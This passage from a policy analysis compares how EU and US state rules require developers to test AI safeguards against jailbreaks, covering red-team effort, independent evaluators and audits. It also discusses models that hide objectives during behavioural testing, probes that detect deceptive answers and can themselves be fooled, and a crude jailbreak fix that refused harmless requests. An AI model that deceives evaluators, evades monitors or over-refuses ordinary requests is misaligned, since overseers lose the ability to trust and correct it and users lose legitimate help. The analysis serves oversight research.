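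Paul and Nandy also tried their checks on a chatbot for financial advice, a high-risk system. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's confidential instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy report that both results failed the minimum, but they don't say what the minimum was or which numbers went into it. This omission is odd, because their method is meant to disclose such numbers. The provider had never tested the chatbot against attackers, so it's unclear what level the provider could have claimed.

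Even if the trial's 200 attacks were a random sample, a measured success rate of 8% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 13%, or a robustness score from about 87% to 95%. A system required to score at least 90% could therefore pass or fail by luck. A standard that adopted the formula would need to fix the number of attacks, or require the lower end of the range of scores to meet the minimum.

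Repeating the tests may be the most useful part of the proposal. The chatbot drew its answers from a collection of documents that its operators regularly rebuilt. Over six weeks, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, and nobody reassessed the system. The Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, but requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and rebuilding a document collection may not count as one. Automatic tests after every change would catch this kind of decline whatever the minimum was. The same applies to attacks, since a new document or tool can give an attacker a new way in.

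### One figure for the whole EU

A fixed EU metric would remove the incentive for providers to make modest claims. Every provider would face the same test, buyers could compare products, and an authority could enforce the rule without arguing about what "appropriate" means. Providers would know in advance what they had to achieve. Certification of face verification shows that a fixed metric can work where the task is narrow and the testers agree on the attacks.

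That success is of little direct use here, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems leaves out those that only verify that a person is who he claims to be, which is the task that the FIDO Alliance certifies. The uses that the Act does list as high-risk give attackers very different things to change. An applicant can rewrite his whole CV, a borrower can change a few entries on a form, and a traveller at a border can change his appearance. A rule that every system must withstand 90% of attacks would mean something different in each case, and for a program that screens CVs it would mean nothing until somebody defined which texts to try.

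A single figure would also become outdated, because providers would train their systems to pass the test and attackers would switch to other methods. The FIDO Alliance can change its list of fakes every year or two, but a harmonised standard has to go through drafting, an enquiry, publication and a review by the Commission. In the meantime, systems that met the old figure would have a presumption of conformity even if people had learned to break them. An authority could rebut the presumption, but it would have to do the testing itself.

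The present approach avoids these problems by leaving nearly everything to the provider, which chooses the metric, the attacks and the threshold, and then usually assesses the result. Leaving any one of these choices to the provider would be tolerable if someone else made the others, but together they allow it to comply by passing an easy test that no outsider sees. Flexibility about the level of robustness is justified because nobody knows the right level for most uses, but flexibility about how the test is run is much harder to justify.

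A better standard would set the same test procedure for everyone and leave most of the required levels of robustness open. It could require attackers who know the system's design but did not help build its defence, a minimum amount of work by those attackers, separate results for each class of attack, and a common format for reporting the results under Article 13. Numerical minimums could be added later for each use, starting with systems whose inputs an attacker can change only in limited ways. A committee setting a minimum for CV programs, which at present would have to choose the number arbitrarily, could then base it on comparable results from dozens of products.

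## Process requirements for frontier AI developers

Companies that build the largest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, fall under Article 15 only if they also sell a high-risk system. They have separate duties for the models themselves in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. None of these rules sets a level of robustness for safeguards. The rules differ mainly in whether they require anyone to test the safeguards by attacking them, and in who learns the result.

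### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find. The article doesn't specify how much effort testers must make or how well a model must resist attacks.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in some of the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test their models. Developers who sign the code must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but the code attaches no figure to "sufficiently". Each developer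 writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, with a safety margin in case attackers get around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable by those criteria, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk.

The Code is much more specific about the testing itself:

- Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to find out how well the safeguards work under attack. The more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it.
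- They must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time.
- Independent outside evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own team.
- The developer must report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the testers' access and resources, the safeguards' limitations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

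A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A developer could deter evaluators by publishing an unattractive call, but it would have to justify their absence to the AI Office and count the extra uncertainty against the model.

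After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for outsiders than the broad non-disclosure agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain about in company bounty programmes.

The Code also deals with results that go out of date. A developer must update its report if something has seriously undermined its case for releasing the model, such as a marked improvement in evaluation methods. A powerful new jailbreaking technique would probably count. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report every six months unless the model's abilities and behaviour have stayed the same. That exception doesn't account for attackers, who can improve while the model stays the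 same.

The Code describes one kind of model thief in detail, but not the attackers who write jailbreaks. Developers must protect their models against theft by several kinds of attacker, including outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For misuse, testers must match the skills of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios include only amateurs can justify a much weaker test.

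If safeguards prove weak, the Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict or recall the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Signing the Code isn't a sufficient defence, since even following it isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

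### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the state laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds, its safeguards and its use of third parties to assess both. The law doesn't require the framework to include an adversarial test.

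New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that these limits were $10 million and $30 million before lawmakers amended the Act in 2026.

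A large developer violates the RAISE Act if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Having weak safeguards is not in itself a violation. If a developer promises to run a standard set of jailbreaks before each release and does so, it has kept its promise even if an outsider then gets past the safeguards in ten minutes.

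The developer may not even have to report the jailbreak. The Act's reportable incidents mostly involve either actual harm, such as deaths, injuries or the results of a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone fits neither description. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 wouldn't have fitted them either.

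In that dispute, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other companies' models found the same flaws. That argument wouldn't qualify a jailbreak for the exception in the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so one careless company couldn't lower the standard for everyone else.

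Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and assesses the developer's compliance and internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini writes that the developer must provide unredacted documents where the auditor needs them, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

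These protections are sensible, but the auditor only has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes AI audits, which examine what a system does, from assurance, which also covers the process behind it. In accounting, by contrast, an auditor checks a company's records against its activities. The Illinois audit seems closest to an accounting audit, because the auditor can complete it without prompting the model.

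The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rule | Must anyone attack the safeguards? | Required level | Independent testers | If the safeguards prove weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the EU Code | Yes | None; "sufficiently robust" in the Code | Yes under the Code, with two exemptions | The Commission can evaluate the model, demand changes, restrict or recall it, and impose fines |
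| California, SB 53 | No | None | Not required; the developer must disclose their role | Penalties only for breaking a duty to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | None | Not required; the developer must disclose their role | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | None | A yearly auditor from 2028, who checks compliance | Penalties for breaking the Act, up to $3 million for a repeated violation |

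The Illinois amount comes from Carahsoft, a software vendor.

### Why regulators ask for plans

In 2003 the political scientists Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when rules of this kind, which they call management-based regulation, make sense. A regulator can intervene when a firm plans its work, carries it out or produces results. It can prescribe equipment if firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. It can set a limit on the results if it can measure them at a reasonable cost. If firms differ and the results are hard to measure, it can require each firm to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. Food-safety plans are one of their examples of this approach.

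Frontier AI fits that last case well. Developers use different safeguards and know far more about them than any regulator, and a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. Coglianese and Colton Crum applied the theory to AI in 2025, arguing that fixed "guardrails" don't suit such a varied and fast-changing technology. They propose "leashes" instead, which allow flexibility but require continued human oversight.

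A testing plan becomes a formality if nobody checks that it is demanding enough. The developer pays for thorough testing, while most of the harm from a missed jailbreak falls on other people, so it has a reason to write an undemanding plan and follow it to the letter. A regulator without technical staff may not notice. Developers also have some reason to test well, since Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales over one jailbreak, but a company can't plan around an order that doesn't state what test it must pass.

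Evidence from other fields is mixed. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in 14 states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Factories under these laws cut their releases by more than the others, though the advantage seems to have faded after about six years. This is encouraging for planning rules in general, but the factories had to report their releases, so outsiders could see whether the plans worked, and nobody was trying to defeat the plans.

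Security certification is a closer comparison because it involves attackers. Researchers at Masaryk University built a tool called sec-certs, which analyses tens of thousands of Common Criteria certification documents and matches certified products with publicly known vulnerabilities. They note that critical flaws have been found even in products with high assurance levels. In 2017, for example, a team that included some of the sec-certs researchers found that certified Infineon chips generated weak cryptographic keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

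The sec-certs team also found that some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. What a process requires therefore seems to matter, although the pattern could have other causes. Simple products may have fewer flaws anyway, and researchers look harder for flaws in popular ones.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, ask whether outside evaluators could check what these rules presume. They compare 21 laws, codes and guidelines, including Article 55, the EU Code and SB 53. For each, they estimate how much access to a model the accepted evidence requires and how much access outside evaluators usually get. They call the difference the audit gap.

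Most evaluators can run only behavioural tests, sending inputs and observing outputs. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that successfully conceals its objective during the test produces the same record as a model with no hidden objective, however long the test runs.

They rate each set of rules by whether independent evaluators could check the claims behind it. Sixteen get amber, which means evaluators could partly check the claims with special access. Three get red, which means the necessary access isn't available at scale. These are SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and the EU's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment. Only Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly green, because most of its claims concern things a tester can measure directly. A United Nations resolution has no rating.

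The ratings are rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They list the EU Code as assuming behavioural evidence alone, although it provides for access to a model's internal signals where appropriate. SB 53 and Article 55 get different colours despite having the same access code. They also claim that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that it has them. The argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the ratings or on the claim about penalties.

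Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for robustness. They are right when somebody has specified the inputs, for example as a list of typing errors. But behavioural tests aren't sufficient for jailbreaks, because failed attacks can't prove that no practical jailbreak exists. Still, a tester with more time, skill or access has a better chance of finding one, whereas a hidden objective might escape any amount of behavioural testing. It therefore makes sense for a rule to require more effort in testing safeguards.

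Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a concept in the model's internal signals. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe might also show whether a model recognises a disguised request as harmful. But a probe is still a classifier, so an attacker can search for inputs it misclassifies, as Carlini and Wagner did with detectors for altered pictures.

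In their proposed trial, an independent body sets the minimum thresholds, and the evaluator publishes a report whatever the outcome. Both features would suit tests of safeguards. The trial also caps the evaluator's computing budget at about a day on one graphics processor, partly to prevent "adversarial fishing". That cap is reasonable when someone is only reproducing a measurement, but it would suit tests of safeguards badly because they consist of searching for failures.

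### Two developers with the same paperwork

Suppose two fictional developers, Alder and Birch, publish identical frameworks. Each promises to test its safeguards against jailbreaks before release, use outside help where appropriate and correct serious weaknesses. All the figures here are also invented.

Alder runs 2,000 jailbreaks from public collections. None works, and Alder releases its model.

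Birch pays an independent team of four to attack its system for 20 working days. The team knows how the filters work, uses accounts that Birch has agreed not to ban, and bases each attempt on what it learned from the last. On the twelfth day it finds a universal jailbreak. Birch trains a new filter, and a second team then attacks the repaired system for 20 days without getting past its filters.

A regulator may learn much less from Alder's clean result than from Birch's. He might start by assuming that each system is as likely to be weak as strong. If 99% of strong systems and 95% of weak ones would pass Alder's test, a pass lowers the probability that Alder's system is weak only from 50% to 49%. Birch's second team might fail to break 70% of strong systems but only 10% of weak ones, in which case its failure lowers the probability that Birch's system is weak from 50% to 12.5%.

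Both developers would probably meet a limit on the success rate of public jailbreaks. They might also meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, because it uses a fixed set of attacks. A rule that counted reported jailbreaks would even favour Alder.

California and New York would have no clear grounds to act against either company, because both kept their promises. The companies' transparency reports must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, so an attentive reader might notice the difference. The states could act against Alder if it described its test misleadingly, for instance by claiming that experts had tried to break the system. But the RAISE Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and "we found no successful attacks" is true.

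The Illinois auditor would see both developers' records and could confirm that both had substantially complied. The audit would distinguish between them only if their shared framework had committed them to adaptive attacks by outsiders. That gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, just as Paul and Nandy's formula rewards a provider for claiming a lower level of robustness. The auditor must follow best practices, so the audit could become stricter if the profession decides that a competent auditor should test safeguards directly, but nothing in the Act seems to guarantee this.

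The EU Code is the only one of the four that should distinguish Alder from Birch. Old jailbreaks from public collections are hardly a state-of-the-art test now that Nasr and colleagues have broken twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Alder would also need independent evaluators or an exemption, and would have to tell the AI Office how much access and time its testers had. An official could then see the difference and ask for a better test, but much would still depend on the official's judgement because the Code doesn't explicitly rule out static attacks.

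### What an inspector could check

A rule could reduce that discretion without setting a level of robustness. Five features of Birch's process leave records that an inspector can examine:

- Access and budget: what the attackers knew about the safeguards, which versions of the model they could use, whether the developer could ban them, and how many days and how much computing they had. Contracts and logs would show this. A regulator could set minimums, much as the EU Code describes a thief with €1 million.
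- Independence: who chose the attackers, who paid them, and whether the fee or future work depended on the result. Illinois forbids the first kind of dependence for auditors, but a developer can still hire whoever was gentlest last time. A regulator could assign teams from an approved list and ask how often each team breaks systems known to be weak.
- Publication: whether every test led to a report, including those that went badly. Developers would have to register each test before it begins, or they could drop the embarrassing ones.
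- Triggers for retesting: a new model version, a changed filter, a new tool for an agent, or a published attack that worked on a similar system. The inspector can compare the date of each event with the date of the next test.
- Time to repair: how long the developer took from learning of a jailbreak until an outside team could no longer make it, or close variants of it, work.

New York requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, but neither New York nor the EU Code sets a deadline for repairing a jailbreak. A short fixed deadline could do harm, because the quickest repair is often a crude filter that also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 had this side effect even though the company had more than two weeks to work on it. A better rule might require developers to restrict the affected abilities quickly, give them more time for a proper repair,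 and require them to measure how many ordinary requests the new filter refuses.

A test with all five features could still be a poor one, and skilled attackers are scarce. Seth and Sankarapu note that the main outside evaluators are mostly in the United States and Britain, so a strict rule could leave several developers competing for the same few teams. Regulators could begin with the harms where one successful jailbreak would matter most, such as help with biological weapons, and accept lighter testing elsewhere until more people can do the work.
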